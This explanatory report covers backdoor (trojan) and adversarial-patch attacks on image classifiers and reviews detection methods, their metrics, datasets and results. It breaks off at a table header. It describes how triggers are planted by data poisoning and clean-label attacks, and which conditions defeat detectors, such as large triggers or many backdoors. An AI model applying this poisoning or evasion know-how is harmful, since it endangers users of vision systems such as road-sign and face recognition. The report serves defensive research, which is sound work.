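# Detecting backdoors and adversarial patches in image classifiers: methods and how their accuracy varies between datasets

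## What are backdoors and adversarial patches, and what counts as detecting one?

A backdoor in an image classifier is a rule that an attacker plants in the model before deployment. The model behaves normally on ordinary pictures, but when a picture contains a particular mark, the *trigger*, it outputs a class the attacker chose, the *target class*. Some researchers call this a trojan. An *adversarial patch* is a visible region of a picture, often a printed sticker, whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make an untampered classifier misclassify many different images. The usual concerns about both attacks are misread road signs and fooled face-recognition locks.

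An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. The classifiers in this report are neural networks, which compute these probabilities through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The intermediate numbers are the image's *features*. A training algorithm goes through thousands of labelled images and adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the given labels. Developers then measure *clean accuracy*, the share of unaltered test images kept out of training that the model classifies correctly.

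### Planting a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who lacks the computers to train a large network, and so pays a contractor to train one or downloads a ready-made model. The customer tests the model on held-out images and accepts it if its accuracy is high enough, so a backdoored model has to pass this test.

Their simplest demonstration used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The attacker copies a random share of the training images and adds a mark to the bottom right corner of each copy, either one bright pixel or a small pattern of them. The attacker then labels each copy with the target class instead of the digit it shows, adds the copies to the training set, and trains a standard network without changing its architecture. To fit the copies, the network has to learn to output the target class when the corner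 is marked, whatever the digit. Because that corner is dark in the genuine MNIST images, learning this rule hardly affects how the network classifies them.

Gu and colleagues ran the single-pixel attack 90 times, once for each pairing of a true digit with a different target digit. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the backdoor, which had 99.5% accuracy, and in some runs it was slightly lower. The attack failed to produce the target label on at most 0.09% of marked images. In a harder version, the network had to classify every marked digit as the next digit up, and it did so for more than 99% of them. That network's average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the one without a backdoor, so a customer choosing by clean accuracy would have picked the backdoored network.

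The same method worked on photographs of American traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the model without the backdoor. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Part of the effect remained after they retrained the model's final layers on Swedish signs, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

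They also found groups of neurons in the traffic-sign model that became active only when the trigger was present. Because a backdoor is stored in the model's weights, a defender may be able to find it without seeing the trigger.

### Attacking a finished model with a patch

An adversarial patch works on a model that has not been tampered with. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) kept the weights of trained models fixed and optimised only the patch. In each round, a program pastes the current patch *p* onto a random training photograph *x* at a random location *l*, after a random rotation and rescaling *t*. It computes the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class ŷ, then adjusts the patch's pixels to raise that probability. Formally, the patch is the *p* that maximises the average of log Pr(ŷ | A(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*)) over these random choices, where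 A is the pasting operation. Because the average covers many backgrounds and positions, the finished patch works on scenes the attacker has never seen.

In the best-known example from Brown and colleagues, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker optimised for "toaster" on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in as a control, was far less effective than the optimised patches. They think the attack exploits the fact that classification datasets give each photograph a single label even when it shows several things. A network trained on these datasets learns to find the most conspicuous item, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

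An attacker does not always need access to the model's internals. Brown's group optimised one patch against four ImageNet classifiers and tested it on a fifth not used in the optimisation. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a defence paper, lists a later attack that builds patches by reinforcement learning without access to the weights. However, on a commercial phone app, the printed patch from Brown's group had some effect only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

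A backdoor attacker can choose almost any mark as the trigger, such as a Post-it or a pair of shop-bought glasses, and alters the model to respond to it. A patch attacker has to find a mark to which the model is already oversensitive. The content of a patch therefore depends on the network, although Brown's group could disguise theirs as a tie-dye peace sign and keep much of its effect. Because a patch leaves no trace in the weights or the training data, a defender can detect it only in the image that contains it.

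### Kinds of trigger

Triggers have become much harder to see since the white square of *BadNets*. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen and colleagues (2017) blended a second picture faintly into the original. The poisoned image is α*k* + (1 − α)*x*, where *x* is the original image, *k* is the trigger picture (a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise) and α is a number between 0 and 1. A small α makes the pattern hard to notice in the training images, and the attacker can increase α when using the backdoor. With 115 poisoned images in a face dataset of around 600,000, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. A wearable trigger, a particular pair of purple sunglasses, succeeded more than 90% of the time with only 57 poisoned images. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data.

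*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image slightly, whereas blending adds something foreign to it. The method lays a coarse grid over the image (4 by 4 points in the experiments), shifts each point by a small random amount, interpolates smoothly to get a shift for every pixel, and applies the same distortion to every attacked image. Models trained in the ordinary way on such images learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping rather than the warp itself, which made them easy to detect. *WaNet* therefore adds training images with other random warps and their correct labels, so that only the chosen distortion would work. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the resulting model reached 94.15% accuracy on clean images and assigned 99.55% of warped ones to the target class. Human testers asked to tell altered images from genuine ones misjudged 28.0% of the images, compared with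 at most 7.7% for four earlier kinds of trigger.

A trigger can also differ from one image to the next. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, used a network from steganography, the craft of hiding messages in images, to encode a short string, such as the name of the target class, as faint noise over the whole image. The noise depends on the image. Nguyen and Tran's earlier *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) trains a generator to produce a separate trigger for every image, and pasting one image's trigger onto another does not activate the backdoor. Li and colleagues argue that the main defences of the time all relied on every attacked image sharing one trigger, which is not the case in these attacks.

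Backdoors also differ in which classes they affect. Most are *source-agnostic*, meaning the trigger works on images of any class. A *source-specific* backdoor works only on images from one or a few classes. In face recognition, for example, the trigger might make the model identify one employee as the chief executive but have no effect on images of anyone else. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that choosing the poisoned images from a single class is not enough to confine the backdoor to that class. On German traffic signs, 200 such images (0.5% of the training set) made the model classify 54.6% of triggered images from all classes as the target class. The attacker also has to include *cover images*, which are images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. With 2% attack images and only 0.1% cover images, the model classified 97%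 of triggered images from the source class as the target, compared with 12.1% of those from other classes. Cover images make the network combine the trigger with the content of the image, and its features for attacked images become much more similar to its features for normal ones.

In the attacks described so far, the poisoned training images have wrong labels, which can expose them. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that a simple check finds some of these images. They hid 100 poisoned images among 50,000, trained a classifier on 1,024 clean examples, and inspected by hand the training images on which that classifier had the highest loss. About 20 of the poisoned images were in the top 300 or so, and they were plainly mislabelled.

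A *clean-label attack* alters only images that already belong to the target class, so their labels still look right to a person. Simply adding a trigger, such as a mark in the corner, works poorly. If a marked picture of a bird is labelled "bird", the network can learn from the bird and ignore the mark. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, only one class exceeded 50% attack success. Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise before adding the mark, so that the mark was easier for the network to learn. One method changed the pixels slightly to confuse another classifier, and the other used an image generator to blend the picture slightly towards a different class. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned images and achieve lower success rates than attacks that change the labels.

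### What a defender can inspect

A defender may examine a trained model, the images submitted to it, or its training data. The access required and the meaning of a detection result differ in each case.

Model inspection classifies a whole model as backdoored or clean. The customer in *BadNets* would need this kind of detection, having a file of weights and no idea what the trigger might be. Inspection methods usually need the weights to compute gradients or read out features, though some only submit images and record the outputs. They generally also need some images known to be clean. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call a clean reference set a standard assumption of the field in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defence. The inspection can take hours because the model is not yet in use.

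Inspecting an incoming image produces a verdict on that image only. This is the only kind of detection that applies to adversarial patches. The detector runs alongside the deployed model and must keep up with it. Some detectors use the model's features, while others use only its outputs. Input inspection has an advantage over model inspection because an attacker must submit the trigger to use the backdoor, but by then the attack is under way.

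Inspecting the training set means judging whether each training image is poisoned. The defender needs the images and their labels, and many methods also need a network trained on them, whose features show which images stand out. A customer who received only the finished model doesn't have the training data, so Nguyen and Tran leave these defences out of their tests. A model can also have a backdoor even if its training set is clean. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describe attackers who edit the weights of a finished model directly, or who flip single bits in the memory of the machine that runs it.

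Most published defences are meant for customers who receive an already trained model. Of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% operate after training, 33% during it, and fewer than 5% before it. These figures include methods that remove backdoors rather than detect them. Some of these methods, such as retraining a suspect model on clean data, can work without first checking whether the model has a backdoor.

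### Measuring a detector

Researchers measure an attack by its clean accuracy and its *attack success rate*, which is the share of images carrying the trigger or patch that the classifier assigns to the target class. Careful authors, including Turner's group, exclude test images that already belong to the target class, because these would count as successes even if the trigger did nothing.

Two more measures describe the detector. The *detection rate*, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacked cases it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of clean cases it flags. A "case" is a whole model, an incoming image or a training image, depending on what the detector inspects, so false-positive rates are not comparable between detectors that inspect different things. A rate of 5% can mean discarding one clean model in twenty or holding up one ordinary photograph in twenty.

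Detectors usually compute a score, and the user sets a *threshold* above which a score counts as an alarm. Suppose three attacked images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.6 catches two of the three attacks with no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three but also flags one clean image. No threshold in this example catches every attack without flagging a clean image. A detection rate is not very informative without its false-positive rate, because a detector that flags every image has a detection rate of 100%.

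Researchers often report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. The six images above form nine attacked-clean pairs, and the attacked image scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC covers every threshold, including ones that nobody would use, so two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely in how many attacks they catch at a false-positive rate of 1%. For anyone running a detector, the detection rate at that false-positive rate matters more than the AUROC.

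When attacks are rare, even a detector with a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. For example, if a service receives 1,000,000 images, of which 1,000 carry a trigger, a detector with a detection rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 980 of the attacked images. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 clean images, so only about 9% of its 10,970 alarms are real.

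Catching the last 20 attacks would barely help, because even with a detection rate of 100%, only about 9% of alarms would be correct. Lowering the false-positive rate would help more, but it would have to fall to roughly 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. In a test with equal numbers of attacked and clean images, 99% of the same detector's alarms are correct, because the share of attacked images, the *base rate*, is much higher. The same arithmetic applies to someone who screens a large library of downloaded models, few of which have been tampered with.

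### The datasets

Researchers measure all these rates on a few public image collections, and how demanding a test is depends a good deal on which collection they use.

| Dataset | Image size (pixels) | Colour | Classes | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 | Greyscale | 10 | Handwritten digits |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28 | Greyscale | 10 | Clothes, shoes and bags |
| SVHN | 32 × 32 | Colour | 10 | Digits from photographed house numbers |
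| GTSRB | 15 × 15 to 250 × 250, often resized to 32 × 32 | Colour | 43 | German traffic signs |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | Colour | 10 | Animals and vehicles |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | Colour | 100 | Animals, plants, people, objects and scenes |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64 | Colour | 200 | A reduced subset of ImageNet |
| ImageNet-1K | Varies, often resized to 224 × 224 | Colour | 1,000 | Photographs of objects and animals |

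Several of these datasets were deliberately designed to resemble others. *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) copies the size, format and training-test split of MNIST, so that a researcher can swap one for the other by changing a web address. Like MNIST, SVHN is used for recognizing digits, but its digits come from Google Street View, according to Hugging Face's description of the data. TensorFlow lists 73,257 of them for training and 26,032 for testing. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 hold 60,000 images each, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so it has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet* also lists 500 per class for Tiny ImageNet.

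The CIFAR and ImageNet collections consist of *natural images*, meaning photographs of real scenes and objects. SVHN and GTSRB fall in between, since they are colour photographs of things designed to be easy to read. The GTSRB training images come in tracks of 30 pictures of the same physical traffic sign (*GTSRB dataset*, the official page), which matters for splitting the data.

The amount of data per picture varies more than the table suggests. An MNIST image consists of 784 numbers and a CIFAR image of 3,072, because colour takes three values per pixel. An ImageNet photograph at 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528. ImageNet-1K, the thousand-class set from the annual competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), has more than 1.2 million training images. Training on all of it takes a lot of computation, and "ImageNet" in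 a paper on backdoors can mean a smaller subset. Li and colleagues used 200 of the classes, with 500 training images from each. In the review by Abad and colleagues, over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K.

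## Can a hidden trigger be reconstructed from a suspect model?

*Trigger inversion* can often reconstruct a hidden trigger, at least roughly, when the trigger is a small mark that looks the same on every image. It uses an optimisation program to search for a small image change that makes the model assign many different images to one class. Like most model inspection methods, it usually needs some clean images.

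Finding such a change does not show that anyone tampered with the model, because adversarial patches have the same effect on clean models. A defender who allows a large enough pattern will therefore find one for almost any class. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) proposed comparing how large the pattern has to be for each class in *Neural Cleanse*.

### Neural Cleanse

If a white square of 4 × 4 pixels makes a backdoored model label every digit "7", the smallest change that produces this label on all images covers at most 16 pixels. Making the model label every digit "3" should require changing many more pixels, because the change has to override what the images show without the help of a trigger.

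The search runs once for each class *t*. It adjusts a mask *m*, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, and a pattern *p*, which holds a colour for each. Together they turn a clean image *x* into

*x′* = (1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*,

multiplying pixel by pixel. Where *m* is 1 the pattern replaces the image, and where *m* is 0 the image stays as it was. Earlier attacks used only 0 and 1, but the values in between let an optimiser improve the mask in small steps. The optimiser minimises

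ℓ(*t*, *f*(*x′*)) + λ|*m*|

over the clean images, where *f* is the model, ℓ is the classification loss for class *t*, and |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values. The first term falls as the model becomes more confident in class *t*, and the second falls as the mask shrinks. The weight λ balances the two. The program changes λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still end up in class *t*.

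This gives one mask size per class. To decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small, Wang, Yao and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD). They take the median of the sizes, compute each size's distance from it, and take the median of those distances. The *anomaly index* of a class is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, since an unusually large mask doesn't indicate a backdoor.

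In an invented example, a ten-class model has mask sizes 50, 52, 48, 55, 47, 51, 49, 53, 54 and 12. The median is 50.5, and the median distance from it is 2.5. The last class has an index of 38.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5), or about 10.4. The next highest index, for the mask of size 55, is 1.2. An ordinary standard deviation would separate the classes less clearly, because the small mask inflates the standard deviation to about 12. The last class would be only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean.

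The first tests covered six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Four of the backdoored models classified MNIST digits, GTSRB traffic signs, and faces from the YouTube Face and PubFig datasets. Their trigger was a white square covering roughly 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition models with 2,622 classes, which other researchers had backdoored by designing a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons and then retraining the model to respond to it. All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3 and all the clean ones stayed below 2, but about a dozen models are too few to estimate error rates reliably. In two of the backdoored models, the method flagged the target class but also flagged others by mistake. There were 23 of these among the 1,283 classes of the YouTube Face model and one in a 2,622-class model.

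The recovered triggers were usually smaller than the planted ones. The recovered mask had a size of 12 on MNIST, compared with 16 for the real square, and 171 on PubFig, compared with 576. In the four models with white squares, the pattern appeared in the right place. In the two 2,622-class models, it appeared elsewhere in the image, looked different and was less than a fifth of the original's size. Yet all six recovered triggers caused more than 97.5% of images to be classified as the target class, and they activated the same neurons as the originals. The search recovers the smallest pattern it can find that sets off the backdoor, which may not be the one the attacker uses.

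*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, offers a reason why such an inexact search succeeds. Slightly altering an image that carries the trigger often changes a backdoored model's output very little. Many near-copies of the trigger therefore work too, and the optimiser can succeed by finding any of them.

Running one search per class took 5.2 hours on one graphics card for YouTube Face, at 14.6 seconds per class, and a full search of the largest models could take up to 17 days. To save time, Wang, Yao and colleagues stopped every search after about ten steps, then finished the searches only for the 100 most suspicious classes and another 100 random ones for comparison. This took 1.3 hours on YouTube Face and still identified the right class.

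The size comparison fails when the planted trigger is itself large. On GTSRB, white squares bigger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, produced masks similar in size to those of clean classes. The limit was 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face, where a larger pattern is needed to make the model predict a clean class. Planting many backdoors in one model also hides them, because small masks are then no longer unusual. On GTSRB, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes each had their own backdoor.

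The search can also miss source-specific backdoors, because it looks for a pattern that works on images of every class. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggested searching each pair of source and target classes separately, and this worked on the one MNIST backdoor they tried.

### Searching pairs of classes, with a proper test

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) describes a detector that tests every ordered pair of a source class *s* and a target class *t*, which makes 90 pairs for ten classes. For each pair, it looks for a single perturbation *v* that, when added to the pixel values, makes the model classify at least 80% of the clean images of class *s* as *t*. The search starts from *v* = 0 and repeatedly changes *v* in the direction that raises the average probability of *t*. It stops once 80% of the images are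 classified as *t* and records the size of *v*. There is no mask, so the trigger may cover the whole image as long as it is faint.

They also replaced the fixed threshold, which stays the same however many classes the defender searches. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% would lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, so a clean ten-class model would have at least one flagged class about 21% of the time. A clean model with 1,283 classes would have about 29 flagged classes. Real mask sizes may not be normally distributed, and the clean YouTube Face model raised no alarm, but the defender can't control the false-positive rate with a fixed threshold.

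The test by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis uses the reciprocal *r* = 1/size, so a suspiciously small perturbation gives a large *r*. They assume that a backdoor has a single target class, so at most *K* − 1 of the *K*(*K* − 1) pairs in a model with *K* classes can involve the backdoor. When *K* is 10, that is 9 of the 90 pairs. They set aside the 9 largest values of *r* and fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the other 81. The fit allows for some of the 9 largest being ordinary values.

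Let *G*(*r*) be the probability under this curve that a clean pair gives a value of *r* or less. The probability that the largest of all the values in a clean model would be at least as large as the observed maximum is

*p* = 1 − *G*(*r*max)^(*K*(*K* − 1)).

The test flags the model if *p* is below a threshold θ. If the curve fits, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for clean models, so θ is also the false-positive rate. A θ of 0.05 should flag 5% of clean models. Suppose a model has 90 pairs, and only one clean pair in 1,000 would give a value as large as the observed maximum. Then *p* is 1 − 0.999^90, or 0.086, and the model passes at that threshold. If only one clean pair in 10,000 would give a value that large, *p* is 0.009 and the test flags the model.

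They compared this test with Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, using 25 models of each kind and 100 clean images per class. One trigger changed four pixels, and the other added a chessboard pattern, too faint to see, over the whole image.

| Models | Flagged by the pair test (θ = 0.05) | Flagged by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel trigger, one source class | 92% | 36% |
| Chessboard trigger, one source class | 92% | 16% |
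| Chessboard trigger, nine source classes | 100% | 100% |
| Clean | 0% | 16% |

For the backdoored models, the table counts an alarm only if the method identified the right target class and, for the pair test, a correct source class as well. Neural Cleanse did well when the trigger worked on images of all nine other classes, the case it was designed for. With another setting, it detected 64% of the single-source chessboard backdoors but also flagged 28% of the clean models.

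The threshold controls the false-positive rate only approximately. With θ at 0.2, the pair test should have flagged about 5 of the 25 clean models, but its five versions each flagged between zero and two because the Gamma curve did not fit the clean values exactly. With only 25 clean models, a version with no false alarms could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 11%. When the researchers fitted the curve to all 90 values instead of setting aside the largest, detection of the three kinds of backdoor fell to between 44% and 52%.

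Searching 90 class pairs took an average of 698 seconds per model, compared with 912 for Neural Cleanse's search of ten classes. Each pair search uses images from only one class, and moving these to the target class is easier than moving images from nine classes. Detection stayed above 80% with only ten clean images per class and levelled off above about 25 images per class.

The method assumes that the trigger is a small change added to the image. The original version failed when the trigger instead replaced a patch of pixels. A modified version, which searches for a small change to the features in the network's first layer, detected it.

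Visible objects used as triggers, such as a tennis ball in a photograph of a dog, need a different approach because they are not small changes to the image. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020) fix the size of the pattern and measure how well it works. For each pair of classes, they optimise the contents of a small square and record the share of source images that the model then assigns to the target class. They repeat this for several widths and flag the model if the highest average share exceeds a threshold. The square can sit anywhere in the image if the attacker varied the object's position in the training images, because the network then learned to respond to it everywhere. The network may not respond this way to a trigger that always sat in the same corner. In their tests, moving such a trigger by one row or column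 severely weakened it.

### ABS: starting from single neurons

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, found that Neural Cleanse can also fail because its optimiser settles on the wrong pattern. They planted a yellow rectangle as a trigger for "airplane" in a CIFAR-10 model. Across random starting points, Neural Cleanse found something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and a shape resembling a wing the other 40%. For the class "deer", which had no backdoor, it found a shape like antlers. Wings and antlers are useful for recognising airplanes and deer, and a wing-shaped mask is not clearly smaller than the masks for other classes.

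Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) starts by testing individual neurons inside the network. It runs the model on a clean image, varies one neuron over a wide range while holding the others in its layer at their observed values, and records how each class's score changes. In a backdoored model, Liu and colleagues expect to find a neuron that, within a certain range of values, raises one class far above the rest whatever the image shows. A neuron for an ordinary feature often raises several classes or has a strong effect only on some images. ABS therefore takes each neuron's weakest effect across all the images, then ranks neurons by the gap between the class they raise most and the class they raise second most.

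The second stage optimises an input pattern that drives a candidate neuron into that range. If the resulting pattern sends all the clean images to the same class, ABS reports a backdoor. This usually fails for an ordinary neuron, because its value can't change much without other neurons changing as well.

A neuron's effect can be computed exactly because, in a network with the usual activation function, each class score follows a series of straight lines as the neuron's value changes. But the number of lines can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and the exact calculation took hours on a complex network. ABS instead samples values and adds more samples where neighbouring points do not lie on a line.

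ABS needed only one clean image per class in tests on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models from six datasets, and it detected over 90% of the backdoors in most settings. Neural Cleanse needed far more data. It detected about 67% of CIFAR-10 triggers covering 6% of the image when given all 50,000 training images, but only 20% when given ten images in total. On the VGG19 network, it detected every trigger covering up to 4% of the image and none covering more than 6%. Wang, Yao and colleagues had found a much higher limit, 18%, on MNIST. ABS also detected triggers that were simple photo filters, such as an Instagram filter that yellows the whole picture. When Liu's group scanned 30 models downloaded from the internet, they found suspicious behaviour in at least one.

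ABS needs few images, but it makes strong assumptions about the attack. Each target class must have only one trigger, the trigger must work on images of any class, and raising a single neuron's activation must be enough to make the model predict the target class. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced attacks may break these assumptions. Testing groups of neurons together would relax the last assumption, but the number of possible groups is enormous.

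### UNICORN: triggers that are not patches

A mask and a pattern can describe a sticker, but they can't describe a warp. *WaNet*, for instance, moves pixels by small amounts, so the change in colour at each position depends on the image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, keep the mask and pattern but apply them after a transformation φ of the image:

*x′* = φ⁻¹((1 − *m*)φ(*x*) + *mp*).

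If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the formula of Neural Cleanse. With a suitable φ, a warp or a colour filter in the original image becomes a fixed pattern in the transformed one. The defender doesn't know φ, so it has to be learned during the search too. For every candidate class, UNICORN trains one neural network to act as φ and a second to reverse it, while optimising the mask and pattern.

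Two networks can learn to turn almost any image into something the model misclassifies, so the search needs constraints. The second network must nearly undo the first one's changes. The mask may cover only 10% of the transformed image, and the altered picture must be close to the original on a standard measure of visual similarity.

The remaining constraint applies to the features in a late layer of the model. Wang, Mei and colleagues observed that in a backdoored model a small part of these features carries the trigger's signal and almost entirely determines the label. On a CIFAR-10 model, they kept that part from triggered images and replaced the rest with features from other, clean images. The model still predicted the target class 95.32% of the time. UNICORN therefore searches for a pattern whose effect survives such a swap. Without this constraint, the average success of the recovered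 triggers in one test fell from 94.25% to 64.56%.

With ten clean images per class, the recovered triggers succeeded on an average of 95.60% of unseen images in tests of eight attacks on models for CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. On one CIFAR-10 network, the recovered trigger for *WaNet* succeeded 99.95% of the time, compared with 61.90% for Neural Cleanse's.

A flexible search might find a working trigger even in a clean model, so a recovered trigger's high success rate doesn't prove that the model is backdoored. A separate test used 20 clean models and 20 backdoored ones for each of three kinds of trigger. UNICORN and Neural Cleanse each flagged one of the clean models and caught 19 of the 20 backdoors whose triggers were patterns of pixels. UNICORN's more general search did much better on unusual triggers. It caught all 20 backdoors triggered by photo filters, compared with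 2 for Neural Cleanse, and 18 of the 20 in the group that represents warping, compared with 8.

### DISTIL: searching with an image generator

Many recovered triggers look like coloured noise. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DISTIL* that these are often just adversarial perturbations that would also fool a clean model. They therefore search among patterns that an image generator can produce, rather than among all possible pixel values.

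They use a *diffusion model*, a generator that turns random noise into a picture through many small steps. For a source class *s* and a target class *t*, each of the 50 steps also nudges the picture in the direction that increases

log(*f*(*t* | *x*) / *f*(*s* | *x*)),

where *f*(*t* | *x*) is the probability that the suspect model gives to class *t*. Because the generator learned from about 64 million images, it favours structured shapes over pixel noise. A little random noise at each step also discourages fragile patterns that would stop working after a slight change. DISTIL accepts the finished picture as a candidate trigger if the suspect model gives class *t* a probability of at least 95%, and otherwise tries again, up to five times.

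To judge the model, DISTIL adds the candidate to held-out images of class *s* and averages the probability of *t* minus the probability of *s* over these images. The model's score is the highest average over all pairs of *s* and *t*. The reasoning is that a planted shortcut carries over to new images far better than a chance weakness does.

The search uses no data, but the score requires images from the source classes, so Mirzaei and colleagues' term "data-free" applies only to the search. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) had already described a detector that can search without clean data, starting from a noise image and looking for changes that strongly activate the network's neurons.

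The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of classes, so the full search is slow for models with many classes. A faster version tests each target class with only the source class whose average features are least similar to the target's. On models from the TrojAI competition, this lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points. Replacing the diffusion model with an ordinary search over pixels lowered it by 9 to 24 points, which is good evidence that the method depends mainly on the diffusion model.

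The main comparison used 100 clean models and a public collection of backdoored models called BackdoorBench. For four of the attacks, the table gives the share of CIFAR-10 models that each method correctly classified as backdoored or clean.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | ABS | UNICORN | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* (fixed mark) | 76.4% | 73.5% | 82.9% | 94.9% |
| Blended picture | 65.2% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 93.4% |
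| Input-aware (a different trigger for each image) | 58.1% | 53.9% | 73.1% | 93.2% |
| *WaNet* (warp) | 63.7% | 57.4% | 65.3% | 84.4% |

DISTIL averaged 88.5% over eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, though another inversion method, BTI-DBF, did slightly better against the WaNet attack. These figures combine missed backdoors and false alarms in one number, so they don't show how many clean models each method would reject.

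The older methods did much worse in the DISTIL comparison than in their own papers. UNICORN classified 92.5% of models correctly in its own test of warping-type triggers, but only 65.3% on *WaNet* in the DISTIL comparison. Part of the gap could be due to the newer network designs in the DISTIL test, or to the DISTIL team running the competing methods itself. A shortage of clean images is an unlikely explanation, because the older methods were given 1% of the clean data, which for CIFAR-10 is about 50 images per class, and UNICORN originally used ten.

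Mirzaei's group also checked whether the recovered trigger pointed to the right target class, using GTSRB models in which the trigger worked on all classes. DISTIL named the correct class in 65% to 85% of cases, depending on the attack, while it told backdoored GTSRB models from clean ones with 83% to 92% accuracy. Neural Cleanse named the correct class in only 20% to 65% of cases. The methods therefore probably flag some backdoored models because of a pattern that has little to do with the planted trigger.

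## Can a model be judged without reconstructing the trigger?

Several methods can judge a model without reconstructing the trigger. They are faster than trigger inversion and, in their designers' own tests, more accurate. But almost all of them have to compare the suspect model with other models, and their error rates depend heavily on which models they use.

Two families of methods judge a model without reconstructing the trigger. *Learned judges* are classifiers that take a whole model as input. The defender trains many clean and backdoored networks, then trains the judge to tell them apart. *Signature methods* start from a theory about the trace a backdoor leaves, such as unusually large weights for one class, and measure that trace in the suspect model.

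### Learned judges

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, judge a model by its outputs on a few specially made images. The defender first trains hundreds of clean and backdoored reference models for the same task. A program feeds *M* probe images to each one and records the *logits*, the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. With *K* classes, this gives *K* × *M* numbers per model, and a simple classifier *h* turns them into a probability that the model has a backdoor. The program then adjusts both *h* and the pixels of the probe images to minimise

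Σₙ L(*h*(*f*ₙ(*z*₁), …, *f*ₙ(*z*_M)), *c*ₙ) + λ Σₘ R(*z*ₘ).

Here *f*ₙ is the *n*th reference model, *z*ₘ is a probe image, *c*ₙ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, L is the classification loss, and R penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The reference models' weights stay fixed, but the program switches off random neurons during the search so that the probes do not depend on the details of one network.

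Testing a new model takes only *M* passes through it. For a traffic-sign model this took about 20 milliseconds, compared with 30 minutes for a version of Neural Cleanse that searched every pair of classes. Kolouri's group think the method works because each probe becomes a collage of many possible triggers, and a backdoored network responds to some part of it.

The experiments used 1,800 models trained on MNIST, 1,000 on CIFAR-10, 4,000 on GTSRB and 2,000 on Tiny ImageNet, half of them backdoored. Each trigger was a small patch that worked on images from one source class. Ten patches appeared in the reference models and ten others in the test models. The table gives AUROC values. Its noise column shows the best result with one, five or ten random-noise images instead of optimised probes.

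| Dataset and network type | Random noise | 1 probe | 5 probes | 10 probes |
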